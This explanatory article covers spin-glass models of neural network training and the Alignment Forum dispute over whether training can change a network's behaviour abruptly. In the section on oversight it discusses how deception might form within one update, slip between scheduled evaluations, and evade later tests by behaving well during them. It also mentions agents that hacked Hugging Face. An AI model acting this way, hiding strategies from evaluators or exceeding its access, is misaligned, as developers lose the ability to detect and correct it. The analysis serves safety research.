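# Spin-glass models of neural network training and what they predict about abrupt changes in learned behaviour

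## What is a spin glass, and how can a neural network be described as one?

A spin glass is a magnet whose atoms interact in conflicting ways. Each atom has a small magnetic moment, called its spin. In iron, neighbouring spins have a lower energy when they point the same way, and below a critical temperature most of them do. In a dilute alloy, such as copper containing a little manganese, the interaction between two manganese atoms changes sign with the distance between them. Because these atoms are randomly placed, some pairs have a lower energy when their spins are aligned and others when their spins are opposed. As the alloy cools, the spins freeze in directions that look random. *Spin-glass dynamics* (Dahlberg, González-Adalid Pemartín et al., 2025) traces the field to Cannella and Mydosh's 1972 measurements of gold-iron alloys, which showed a cusp in the magnetic response where earlier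 work on similar alloys had found only a rounded bump.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them until the function fits a set of examples. As in a spin glass, many variables are in conflict, because different examples can require opposite changes to the same weight. Physicists have applied spin-glass mathematics to neural networks since the 1980s. A tiny change in a spin glass's interactions can completely reorganise its lowest-energy state, and this property has been used in arguments about AI training. Whether it matters for a network depends on whether the question is about the best-fitting weights, the path training takes towards them, or a single update along the way.

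### Three spins in conflict

Take three spins, each up (+1) or down (−1), and give every pair a coupling $J$. A positive coupling lowers the energy when the two spins agree, a negative one when they differ:

$$E = -(J_{12}s_1s_2 + J_{23}s_2s_3 + J_{13}s_1s_3)$$

With all three couplings at +1, two of the eight configurations (all up and all down) have an energy of −3. If $J_{13}$ is −1 instead, spin 2 should agree with spin 1 and spin 3 with spin 2, but spin 3 should oppose spin 1, so no configuration satisfies all three couplings. Six of the eight violate one coupling each and have an energy of −1, and the other two have an energy of +3.

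Physicists call this frustration. By the general test in Castellani and Cavagna's *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, a loop of spins is frustrated if the product of its couplings is negative. If you start anywhere on such a loop and set each spin to satisfy its coupling to the previous one, you have to flip the first spin when you return to it. The triangle also shows that frustration raises the energy of the low-energy states and increases their number. Dahlberg and colleagues describe the same effect in large systems.

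It also makes the optimal configurations sensitive to small changes in the couplings. If $J_{13}$ is −0.99 instead of −1, the best configurations have all three spins aligned, at an energy of −1.01, because violating the weakest coupling raises the energy least. If $J_{13}$ is −1.01, the best configurations are instead ones in which spins 1 and 3 differ. This 2% change in one coupling replaces the optimum, but the lowest energy is still −1.01.

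### Two model energies

In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick wrote down a spin glass in which every one of $N$ spins interacts with every other:

$$E_{\mathrm{SK}} = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

The couplings $J_{ij}$ are random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N}$. This scaling keeps the total influence on each spin near 1 as the model grows, because the roughly $N$ random contributions partly cancel and add up to about $\sqrt{N}$ times the size of a single contribution. The couplings stay fixed while the spins change, which physicists call quenched disorder.

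The SK model is a "mean-field" model because its spins have no distances between them. Whether mean-field results also hold for magnets in three dimensions is, according to Castellani and Cavagna, one of the field's hardest open problems. This is less of a concern for a neural network, because the weights of a fully connected layer have no positions in space.

The comparison with deep networks mostly uses a relative of the SK model, the spherical $p$-spin model, which Pacco (2025), in *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes*, treats as the prototype of a glassy system. Its energy sums products of $p$ spins at a time:

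$$E_p = -\sum_{i_1<\dots<i_p} J_{i_1\dots i_p}\,s_{i_1}\cdots s_{i_p}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2 = N$$

For $p=3$ the couplings have variance $3/N^2$, which again keeps the energy proportional to $N$. The spins here are real numbers constrained only by a fixed sum of squares, so a configuration is a point on a high-dimensional sphere. This spherical version suits a comparison with gradient-based training because the configuration can move in small steps that lower the energy, whereas spins restricted to +1 or −1 can only flip.

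The structure of the spherical model's glass phase depends on $p$. With $p=2$, the energy is a quadratic form whose only minima are one configuration and its mirror image. *Beyond Ising SK* (2022) accordingly reports a glass phase that does not break up into many unrelated states. The glass phase does break up this way for $p\geq 3$, the case Crisanti and Sommers solved in 1992.

### Temperature, equilibrium and overlap

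Heat keeps disturbing the spins. If a system at temperature $T$ has long enough to settle, the probability of finding it in configuration $s$ becomes

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-E(s)/T}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution is the Gibbs measure, and a system that has reached it is in equilibrium. In the frustrated triangle with couplings of equal strength, the two bad configurations together hold 25% of the probability at infinite temperature, 18% at $T=10$ and 0.6% at $T=1$. As $T$ falls to zero only the lowest-energy configurations survive. So when a physicist computes the zero-temperature equilibrium of a loss function, the answer concerns the best possible fit.

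The Gibbs measure describes where a system ends up if it settles, but contains no information about time. Spin glasses are the standard example of systems that do not settle. Dahlberg and colleagues report that no experiment to date has reached equilibrium below the freezing temperature. A real sample moves towards equilibrium more and more slowly as it gets older, which is known as ageing.

To describe the frozen state one needs a suitable number to measure. The average spin works for iron, but in a spin glass it is zero both above and below the transition, because the frozen directions cancel. The remedy is to take two copies of the system with identical couplings, let them evolve independently, and compare them spin by spin:

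$$q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{(1)} s_i^{(2)}$$

The overlap, $q$, measures how similar two configurations of spins are. Identical configurations have $q=1$, unrelated ones have $q$ near 0, and configurations with every spin reversed relative to each other have $q=-1$. Two copies of 1,000 up-or-down spins that differ in 100 places have an overlap of 0.8. The overlap is the order parameter of a spin glass, meaning the one number that summarises the state of the whole system. Studies of learning often use the same quantity to compare a network's weights with those of the rule it should learn.

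### What makes a change a phase transition

A control parameter is a quantity that the experimenter sets, such as temperature or, in learning problems, the number of training examples per weight. Usually a small change in the control parameter causes a small, smooth change in the order parameter. At a phase transition, the change is no longer smooth. In a continuous transition, the order parameter has a kink or an infinite slope but does not jump. For example, a ferromagnet's average spin grows continuously from zero as the temperature falls below its critical value, and so does the overlap in the SK model. At a first-order transition, the equilibrium order parameter jumps.

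A case that one can solve on paper shows what such a jump involves. Castellani and Cavagna mention the spherical $p$-spin model with its disorder removed, all couplings being equal and positive, and leave the solution as an exercise. Take $p=3$ and choose units so that the energy is $-Nm^3$, where $m$ is the average spin. Order lowers the energy, but few configurations are ordered: the volume of the sphere at a given $m$ shrinks like $(1-m^2)^{N/2}$. The two effects compete in the free energy per spin,

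$$f(m) = -m^3 - \frac{T}{2}\ln(1-m^2)$$

and equilibrium sits at the lowest value of $f$. Above $T\approx 1.155$ the only minimum is the disordered state, $m=0$. At 1.155 a second minimum appears near $m=0.58$. It has the higher free energy at first, so it is metastable: a barrier protects it although it is not the best state. Cool further, to $T\approx 1.022$, and the two minima tie, with the ordered one now at $m\approx 0.73$. There the equilibrium value of $m$ jumps from 0 to 0.73.

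A system that starts at $m=0$ does not jump when the equilibrium does. The barrier at the transition is only about 0.025 per spin, but the total barrier is $N$ times that. With 1,000 spins, the top of the barrier is less probable than the bottom by a factor of tens of billions. In this model the disordered state remains a local minimum at every temperature above zero, so a large system could cool past the transition and stay disordered. On heating, an ordered system stays ordered past the transition at 1.022 and collapses only at 1.155, the spinodal, where its minimum vanishes. The system can therefore jump at a different temperature from the equilibrium, or never jump.

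Restoring the disorder does not close this gap. Castellani and Cavagna stress that equilibrium and dynamical calculations give different transition temperatures in the random spherical model with $p\geq3$. According to *Beyond Ising SK*, the model's overlap also jumps when glassy order sets in, unless a strong magnetic field smooths the onset.

None of these singularities exists in a finite system. For up-or-down spins, $Z$ is a finite sum of exponentials, each positive and smooth in $T$, so every average computed from it is smooth too. The same is true of the spherical models, which replace the sum with an integral over a sphere of finite size. The change gets steeper as $N$ grows. Near a first-order transition, the probability of the ordered state is roughly $1/(1+e^{N\delta/T})$, where $\delta$ is its free energy per spin minus that of the disordered state. This probability rises from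 1% to 99% as $\delta/T$ falls by about $9.2/N$, which is 0.092 for a hundred spins and 0.0000092 for a million. The width of the transition reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely many spins.

Saying that a network undergoes a phase transition therefore implies that the same change should get steeper, at a predictable rate, as the network and its data grow together. A steep curve from a single network is weak evidence for that trend.

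### Training as motion on a landscape

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, gives the squared difference between output and correct answer as one common choice. Summed over the training examples, it yields a single function $L(w)$ of all the weights $w$, the loss landscape. Gradient descent computes the slope of this function and takes a small step downhill:

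$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope at each step from a few random examples, which takes less computation than using every example but adds noise.

Physicists have a noisy descent of their own, Langevin dynamics, in which the noise stands for heat:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi_t$$

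Here $\xi_t$ is a fresh set of independent standard random numbers, one per weight. With small steps and enough time, Langevin dynamics reaches the Gibbs measure with the loss as its energy. SGD is not guaranteed to do so. Its noise comes from the choice of examples, so it is stronger in some directions than in others and disappears where the network fits every example exactly. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi et al., 2018) calls the Langevin equation "reminiscent" of SGD, which is suitably cautious. It also compares the start of training with a quench, the sudden cooling of a hot sample, because random initial weights correspond to a very high temperature and the descent begins at once.

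### Weights as spins, neurons as spins

There are two ways to turn a network into a spin system. In one, the weights are the spins, the training data are the disorder and the loss is the energy. For the simplest network, a weighted sum of its inputs, a few lines of algebra make the translation exact. Let example $\mu$ have inputs $x_{\mu i}$ and correct answer $y_\mu$. Then

$$L = \frac12\sum_\mu\Big(y_\mu - \sum_i w_i x_{\mu i}\Big)^2 = \text{const} - \sum_i h_i w_i - \frac12\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\,w_i w_j$$

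with $h_i = \sum_\mu y_\mu x_{\mu i}$ and $J_{ij} = -\sum_\mu x_{\mu i}x_{\mu j}$. The right-hand side has the same pair products as the SK energy, plus a field $h_i$ on each weight, and the data fix every coefficient.

But this loss is a smooth bowl with no false minima, so a loss can be written as a spin energy without being glassy. Glassiness requires something more, such as weights restricted to ±1, or more layers, which introduce products of several weights. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) derived the spherical $p$-spin energy from such products, with $p$ equal to the number of layers, under assumptions they described as possibly unrealistic.

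The other translation makes the neurons the spins and the weights the couplings. The standard example is the Hopfield network, a memory that stores patterns of active and silent neurons. As Marc Mézard explains in *Nobel Prize 2024* (Europhysics News, 2024), it does this by strengthening the coupling between two neurons for each stored pattern in which they are in the same state. In symbols, $J_{ij} = \frac1N\sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu$, where $\xi_i^\mu=\pm1$ is the state of neuron $i$ in pattern $\mu$. If the network starts from a damaged pattern and neurons flip whenever that lowers the energy, it settles into the stored original. One stored pattern causes no frustration, because the couplings around any loop multiply to a positive number. Storing more patterns introduces frustration, and with too many, recall fails.

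| | Weights as spins | Neurons as spins |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | the weights, during training | the neurons' activity, while the network runs |
| What stays fixed | the training data | the weights |
| Energy | training loss | energy of an activity pattern |
| Low-energy state | weights that fit the data | a recalled memory |
| A small change in the couplings | a slightly different training set | a slightly different set of weights |
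| Typical case | a network learning from examples | a Hopfield network |

The two pictures are easy to mix up because both involve descent on an energy landscape, but results from one do not carry over to the other. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) describes Hopfield recall as "gradient-like descent", yet no learning takes place during recall. The table's row on small changes matters most for claims about sudden shifts. Suppose a theorem shows that a slight change in the couplings reorganises the lowest-energy state. With weights as spins, this means that swapping a few training examples could make a very different set of weights the best fit. It does not describe what one update does to a network. With neurons as spins, the couplings are the weights, so the theorem does apply to an update, but it describes the pattern into which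 the network settles. A feed-forward network, which passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, does not compute its answer by settling into a pattern.

### From magnets to deep networks

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's solution of their 1975 spin-glass model gave a negative entropy at low temperature, which is impossible for up-or-down spins. Giorgio Parisi found the correct solution in 1979. In 1982 John Hopfield proposed using the many stable states of such systems as memories, and three years later Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky used spin-glass methods to work out how his network behaves. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner reversed the problem by holding the examples fixed and treating the weights as the unknowns, so that the weights became the spins. She then calculated how much of the space of possible weights fits all the examples. During the 1990s physicists used related methods to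 track the training of small networks.

The analogy was revived for deep networks in 2014, when Sagun and colleagues published experimental evidence that the networks' loss surfaces resemble those of spherical spin glasses. Choromanska and colleagues derived the connection mathematically, but Baskerville reports that their derivation drew considerable criticism. He also says that much later work has abandoned deriving a network's loss from a spin glass and instead uses glass-like landscapes to test gradient descent. Parisi shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics. The 2024 prize went to Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, whose Boltzmann machine adds a temperature to Hopfield's network. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explained Hopfield's network to the public by comparing its neurons to atoms and its energy to that of a system of atomic spins.

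## What is claimed by those who expect sudden changes during training?

In December 2021, spin glasses came up in a dispute on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The dispute was in the comments on *Evidence Sets* (2021), a post whose author had collected machine-learning papers to learn about the inductive biases of deep networks (their tendencies to learn some kinds of solution rather than others). The author described the work as exploratory and based on 60 to 80 hours of study guided by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher.

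### The exchange of December 2021

One of the tendencies in the post was "gradual change bias". The author claimed that a single SGD update does not dramatically change a network's decision boundary, the dividing line between inputs that get different answers, so an advanced AI system would not switch to a completely different strategy after an update. The author included this tendency because it seemed intuitive, and its only support was a discussion with Hubinger.

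Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that the claim that networks change smoothly was either obviously wrong or true only in a sense that does not matter for safety. His first reason came from physics, where small causes often have large effects. He cited the Ising spin glass, in which every spin points up or down, as notorious for reorganizing completely after a tiny change. He called this sensitivity to small causes a "universal prior" that anyone arguing for smooth change has to overcome with evidence.

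Gwern's other reasons came from machine learning. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the network gives a different answer. If changing a few pixels can turn "cat" into "dog", he asked, why couldn't an update that changes every weight do the same? He also pointed out that actions are discrete. If a network rates two actions at 0.5000001 and 0.4999999 and takes the higher one, a tiny change can make it take the other. Finally, researchers sometimes want a network to change a lot in response to very little. In meta-learning, they train a network to learn new tasks quickly, and one method, MAML, looks for weights from which a very small update produces very different behaviour for each new task.

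The author conceded, moved the entry to a list of mistakes, and added "sudden shifts in learning" to the main list because of the first paper on grokking. But the author partly disagreed with two of Gwern's reasons. The author wanted to define suddenness by the change in probabilities before the decision. An update that raised the probability of a catastrophic action from 0.9% to 51% would be a stronger finding than one that flipped a tie, and the author thought such updates probably do occur. The author was also less interested in a network behaving differently under different prompts than in training suddenly changing the network itself.

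The author then asked for good papers on spin-glass models that illustrate the point. Gwern had no list. He distrusted such theoretical papers and had not found them helpful, though he hosted a few on his website as early estimates of how networks improve with scale. Instead, he linked to an interactive spin-glass simulation. So the spin glass served as an example of how sensitive nature can be, and neither side cited a spin-glass result about a trained network.

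### Why suddenness matters for oversight

The discussion with Hubinger had been about how developers could catch deception as it begins, using transparency tools to try to infer a network's strategy from its internal activity. If a model switched to another strategy and then back, its developers could treat that as a warning and investigate. They would have much less evidence if the model switched completely in one update.

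Ordinary safety testing has the same weakness, because developers test at intervals. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. Suppose a developer tests a model every 5,000 training updates. A dangerous strategy that takes 20,000 updates to form will be partly formed during about four tests. One that takes 500 updates has a 10% chance of being partly formed during any test. If it forms in a single update, no test can detect it partly formed. The next test may still detect the finished strategy, but by then the model may have followed it for thousands of updates. If the strategy includes behaving well during tests, later tests may miss it too.

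Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explicitly relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities improve fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as computation, research effort and data increase. This would allow the company to test its safety methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next, without needing a method that is safe for arbitrarily capable systems. Less predictable improvements require wider safety margins, and in the extreme case adequate protection becomes impractical. The plan can tolerate some surprises if they are rare, confined to narrow skills and too small to take a model from incapable to reliable in one jump.

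A developer can also monitor training more often. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed a July incident in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training". In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, OpenAI monitors every run in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each piece of text it generates, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a slower signal, the number of misalignment flags across training steps. Such monitoring shortens the time a sudden change goes unnoticed, but it cannot warn of a change that has no early stage. OpenAI also still checks models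 at intervals. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before employees begin using a research model and another before the model's release.

### The spin-glass argument as premises

Gwern did not spell out how a property of magnets leads to a conclusion about SGD. To get there, one needs at least four premises:

1. Tiny changes can completely reorganise a spin glass.
2. A neural network in training is like a spin glass.
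3. The sensitivity belongs to the path that training takes, and not only to the equilibrium state.
4. A reorganised state makes different decisions.

Gwern's remark about tiny changes conflates two properties. Any magnet, including ordinary iron, can change phase after a tiny change in temperature if it is already close to a transition. Spin glasses are special because a tiny change can reorganise their equilibrium state even far from any transition. Physicists call this disorder chaos when the couplings change and temperature chaos when the temperature does. Without this stronger property, the argument applies only to networks that happen to be near a transition. Not all physical systems have this property. For example, a 2% change in one coupling replaces the optimum of the frustrated triangle, but not that of a triangle whose couplings are all positive.

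The similarity between a network and a spin glass has to include the property in question, and the linear network whose loss is exactly a spin energy lacks that property. Whether a real deep network's loss is glassy is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between the start and end of training.

Extending the argument from equilibrium to the training path is harder to justify. With weights as spins, disorder chaos would move the best-fitting weights when the dataset changes slightly, but an update moves the network's actual weights only by the learning rate times the local slope. This holds even though SGD keeps changing the couplings by drawing new examples at every step. The new examples change only the direction and length of the next step, whose size still depends on the slope and the learning rate.

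Training could also be sensitive in another way, with two runs that begin almost identically drifting apart until their weights have little in common. This would make the outcome unpredictable, but the changes during each run need not be sudden. Similarly, a tiny disturbance today can completely change the weather a month from now, but the temperature does not jump from one second to the next.

A complete reorganisation of the weights can leave every decision unchanged. For example, shuffling the hidden neurons of a network with one hidden layer, while each keeps its incoming and outgoing connections, does not change the network's answer to any input. Yet if the layer is large and its weights are random, the overlap between the old and new lists of weights is close to zero. Conversely, a slight change in the weights can alter a close decision.

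If one of these premises fails, so does Gwern's first reason. His other three (adversarial examples, discrete actions and meta-learning) don't depend on spin glasses, but they have their own gaps. To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for the most damaging direction in which to change an input, whereas SGD picks a direction that lowers the loss on a few training examples. The writer of *Evidence Sets* made a related point elsewhere in the thread, that networks filter out random noise rather well, but this is little evidence of how they handle the worst case.

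### Four senses of "abrupt"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "abrupt", which people use for at least four different things.

An equilibrium can change abruptly as a control parameter varies. At normal pressure, the stable form of water changes from liquid to ice at 0 °C, although very pure water can stay liquid well below zero. The equivalent in learning would be a radical difference between the best-fitting weights for 10,000 examples and those for 10,100.

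A change can also be fast compared with the whole process. A child may fall off a bicycle for weeks and then learn to ride in one afternoon. That afternoon may have included a hundred attempts, each a little better than the last, but on a calendar the change looks like a jump.

A single update can also greatly change a network's probabilities by itself, as pulling one card from the bottom can bring down a house of cards.

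Lastly, a discrete choice can flip after a small change in probabilities. Suppose a simple majority decides a two-party election, and one party's support rises from 49.9% to 50.1%. That party now wins instead of losing, although only one voter in 500 has switched.

The original claim in *Evidence Sets* was about single updates. Gwern's example of two nearly equal actions describes a flipped choice, and the author's example of a rise from 0.9% to 51% distinguishes that from a dramatic change in the network. The grokking result that the author then adopted is like the bicycle example, because the improvement was spread over a very large number of updates. Test accuracy began to rise after around 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by 1 million. This is not evidence that one update changes a network dramatically, so the author could have accepted the result without giving up the original claim.

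The choice of score can also make gradual progress look abrupt. A reader commenting on another post by Gwern proposed this as the null hypothesis for sharp transitions. Accuracy gives a point only when the correct answer has the highest probability, so it can stay flat while that probability rises steadily. Scores that require a whole answer to match exactly have a similar effect. If a model gets each symbol of a ten-symbol answer right independently with a probability of 50%, it gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 90% per symbol the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%.

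### Others who expect or doubt sudden changes

Google DeepMind's researchers doubt claims of sudden change, at least in general capabilities. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* they cite Owen's 2024 finding that scores on broad collections of tasks can be predicted to within 20 percentage points when training computation grows tenfold. Individual tasks are less predictable, but the researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one generation. They describe two: GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect. Both models used roughly ten times the training computation of their predecessors, or more. The researchers also cite Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that most apparent jumps disappear under a smoother score.

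They are right not to rely entirely on that argument. In practice, people often need the whole answer to be correct, and researchers may find the smooth score only after the jump has surprised them. The evidence also comes from comparing separate models trained with different amounts of computation, so it is relevant to whether the next model will be a surprise, but hardly to what happens between two consecutive updates of the same model.

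*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), an essay on whether such jumps are real or a mirage, describes the typical pattern, in which performance stays at a trivial level as computation grows and then rises sharply at a point nobody knows how to predict. The plots show computation on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each factor of ten has the same width, so a rise that looks abrupt may take several times as much computation as everything before it.

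Some people expect new behaviour without expecting all of it to arrive suddenly. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* builds on the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" and uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from an increase in scale. Some of its examples, such as uranium, involve a sharp transition, while others, such as specialisation, are more continuous. OpenAI also expects new behaviour as AI scales. It gave "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why rigorous safety arguments for AI are hard to construct, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (September 2026).

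The researchers behind developmental interpretability, who study how structure forms inside a network as it trains, come closer to Gwern's position. They wrote that most of the risk lies in sudden, undesired changes to a model's values or capabilities, and they expected such changes to be common in large models but often hidden. A reader asked why dangerous capabilities should appear suddenly, since training might strengthen the relevant part of a network continuously. The researchers replied that steady growth in this part need not produce steady growth in its effect on the network's overall computation. They added that not all dangerous capabilities need to appear suddenly, but that the ones that do are more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them.

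## Does a real network resemble a spin glass, before or after training?

Gwern's spin-glass argument applies to AI training only if a network in training resembles a spin glass in the relevant ways. Whether it does depends on whether the weights or the neurons are treated as the spins. If the weights are the spins, a deep network's loss takes the form of a spin-glass energy only under assumptions that real networks violate. If the neurons are the spins, the random weights of an untrained network are the couplings of a layered spin glass. Training soon destroys this spin-glass state, at least near its melting temperature.

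### From paths to a spin energy

Choromanska and colleagues started with a network that sorts inputs into two classes. Its neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which multiply a positive input by 1 and any other input by 0. With one input $x$ and one hidden neuron, the network's output is $A\,x\,w_1w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights before and after the neuron, and $A$ is 1 if the neuron's input is positive and 0 otherwise.

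A larger network adds up such products, one for each path from an input to the output. Apart from a constant factor, the output of a network with $p$ layers of weights is

$$Y = \sum_{\text{paths}} A\,x\,w^{(1)}w^{(2)}\cdots w^{(p)}$$

This step is exact. For example, a network that takes 784-pixel images as input and has hidden layers of 500 and 300 neurons and a single output has 542,300 weights and 784 × 500 × 300 ≈ 118 million paths. Each path contributes a product of three weights, so the sum resembles a 3-spin energy with the factors $A\,x$ in place of the random couplings. It becomes a 3-spin energy only under several assumptions.

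Variable independence treats the input on each path as a separate random number drawn from a normal distribution. In the example, the 150,000 paths that start at a pixel all carry that pixel's value, so the model has 118 million independent couplings in place of the 784 numbers in a real image. Choromanska and colleagues also assumed that every path has the same probability of being active, regardless of the input and the weights. Averaging over this activity replaces each $A$ with a constant, which removes the kinks that ReLUs cause in the loss.

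The redundancy assumption is that a network has far fewer distinct weights than connections. The researchers cited findings in support that up to 95% of a large network's weights can be predicted from the others. But their derivation sets the number of distinct weights, $N$, to the $p$-th root of the number of paths. In the example, $N$ is about 490, so 99.9% of the weights would have to be redundant. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they restricted each weight to one of three values and lost less than 2.5% in accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search could still choose each weight's value separately.

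Uniformity means the distinct weights are spread evenly over the connections, so every ordered product of $p$ of them occurs equally often. With 490 distinct weights, there are 490³ ordered triples, about one for each path.

Finally, the researchers fixed the sum of the squared weights, which puts the weights on a sphere, and replaced the kink in the loss function with a coin toss that does not depend on the output. The loss is then a constant plus a multiple of the output, and after rescaling it becomes

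$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N^{(p-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_p=1}^{N} X_{i_1\dots i_p}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_p}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2 = N$$

This is the energy of the spherical $p$-spin model, with the random numbers $X$ as couplings and $p$ equal to the number of layers. (For $p=3$, energies in these units are $\sqrt2$ times those in the formula given earlier.)

This model retains no information about the correct answers. Its couplings are as likely to be positive as negative, so multiplying them by a label of +1 or −1 leaves their statistics unchanged. The model therefore gives the same landscape for a network that learns to recognise digits as for one that memorises random labels, and it cannot explain how a network discovers a rule.

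### Where the critical points lie

The derivation is useful because the mathematicians Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had already counted this energy's critical points, where its slope is zero. A critical point is a minimum if the energy rises in every direction and a saddle if it rises in some directions and falls in others. The Hessian, the matrix of the energy's second derivatives, distinguishes the two. Its eigenvalues measure the curvature in different directions, and each negative eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which the energy falls.

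In the $p$-spin model the Hessian is a random matrix. At a critical point with energy $Nu$, for large $N$, nearly all of its eigenvalues lie between

$$-pu-2\sqrt{p(p-1)} \quad\text{and}\quad -pu+2\sqrt{p(p-1)}$$

and their histogram is a semicircle. For $p=3$ and zero energy, the range is −4.9 to 4.9, so half of the directions lead down. At lower energies the semicircle moves to the right. Its left edge reaches zero when $u=-E_\infty$, where

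$$E_\infty = 2\sqrt{\frac{p-1}{p}}$$

which is 1.633 for $p=3$. Critical points above this threshold are almost certainly saddles from which a large number of directions lead down. Minima, and saddles with only a few downhill directions, lie below it.

But they cannot lie far below it. *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes* (Sagun, Güney and colleagues, 2014) gives the lowest energy for $p=3$ as about $-1.657N$, so all these points lie in a band whose width is 1.4% of the lowest energy. The bottom layer of the band contains only minima, the next also contains saddles with one downhill direction, and the one above that adds saddles with two. For $N=1{,}000$, the leading term of the formula gives about $10^{150}$ critical points in total, of which around half a million are minima.

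Choromanska and colleagues used this to explain why training large networks rarely ends in a bad minimum. Where the loss is high, there is nearly always a direction that lowers it, so descent continues until it nears the top of the band, where every minimum is almost as good as the best one. Reaching the best one would take exponentially long, because the barriers between minima grow in proportion to $N$. They conjectured that SGD in real networks also ends in such a band.

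The band is narrow for three layers but widens with depth. For $p=20$, the same formulas give a threshold of $-1.95N$ and a lowest energy of about $-2.34N$, so a descent that stopped at the threshold would be 17% short of the optimum. The model therefore does not imply that all minima are nearly equivalent in deep networks.

### Tests on small networks

Sagun and colleagues first tested the theory on the 3-spin model itself, running gradient descent from 5,000 random starting points for each system size. In small systems, the final energies were scattered and many were poor. In large systems, nearly all were in a narrow band just above the predicted threshold. Choromanska and colleagues found the same in systems of 25 to 500 spins, with 1,000 starting points per size.

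They then trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Each network started from its own random weights and trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). After rescaling to make the sizes comparable, the losses varied less in larger networks. In networks with up to 100 hidden neurons, only around 1% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were negative, so training had ended at minima or at saddles with few ways down. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500, so finding the lowest training loss mattered less in larger networks.

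These results resemble those of the spin glass, but a network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, so the derivation assigns it $p=2$. In that case the threshold and the lowest energy coincide, and the landscape has only $2N$ critical points, two of which are minima. The experiment therefore found the expected concentration of losses, but in a network that the theory maps to a model with only two minima.

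Sagun and colleagues used deeper networks and a task with a known optimum. They trained a "teacher" with hidden layers of 500 and 300 neurons on half of the MNIST training images. It misclassified 211 of 10,000 test images. They then used its output probabilities as labels for the other half and trained "students" of four sizes on them:

| Student's hidden layers | Training cost | Errors on 10,000 test images (standard deviation) |
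|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.0183 | 326 (11.3) |
| 250 and 150 | 0.0172 | 276 (7.6) |
| 500 and 300 | 0.0170 | 265 (6.6) |
| 1,200 and 1,200 | 0.0168 | 257 (5.2) |

A student at least as large as the teacher could reach zero loss by copying it exactly, with the hidden neurons in any order. Under SGD, however, the loss levelled off near 0.017 in both larger students. The researchers conjectured that this level corresponds to the spin-glass threshold, but they could not tell whether training had stopped at a critical point or become extremely slow in a flat region. They also wrote that the network and the spin glass are not mathematically analogous, because their variables are connected differently, and suggested that both are special cases of a more general phenomenon.

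### What survives without the assumptions

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous discussed the weaknesses of the assumptions in a separate 2015 note and presented removing them as an open problem. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, state flatly that the assumptions do not hold, though they too use them to make the analysis possible.

A landscape can lack bad minima without being that of a spin glass. In 2016 Kenji Kawaguchi proved that in deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs, every local minimum of the squared error is a global minimum, under mild conditions on the data. His proof doesn't assume random inputs or redundant weights. These networks have saddles but no minima that could trap a descent at a high loss. So we can't tell from the similar losses of large networks whether their landscapes have exponentially many nearly equal minima or no traps at all.

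In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021) asked whether the result depends on ReLUs. They approximated other activation functions with straight pieces and repeated the derivation. The new functions add a non-random term to the spin-glass energy, but they don't change the thresholds or the exponential rate at which the number of critical points grows. The layers of critical points change only slightly, with up to two more downhill directions allowed in each. This strengthens the original result in one way, since it isn't limited to one type of neuron. But the choice of activation function can make a large difference to training in practice, so a model that barely depends on it must be missing something important.

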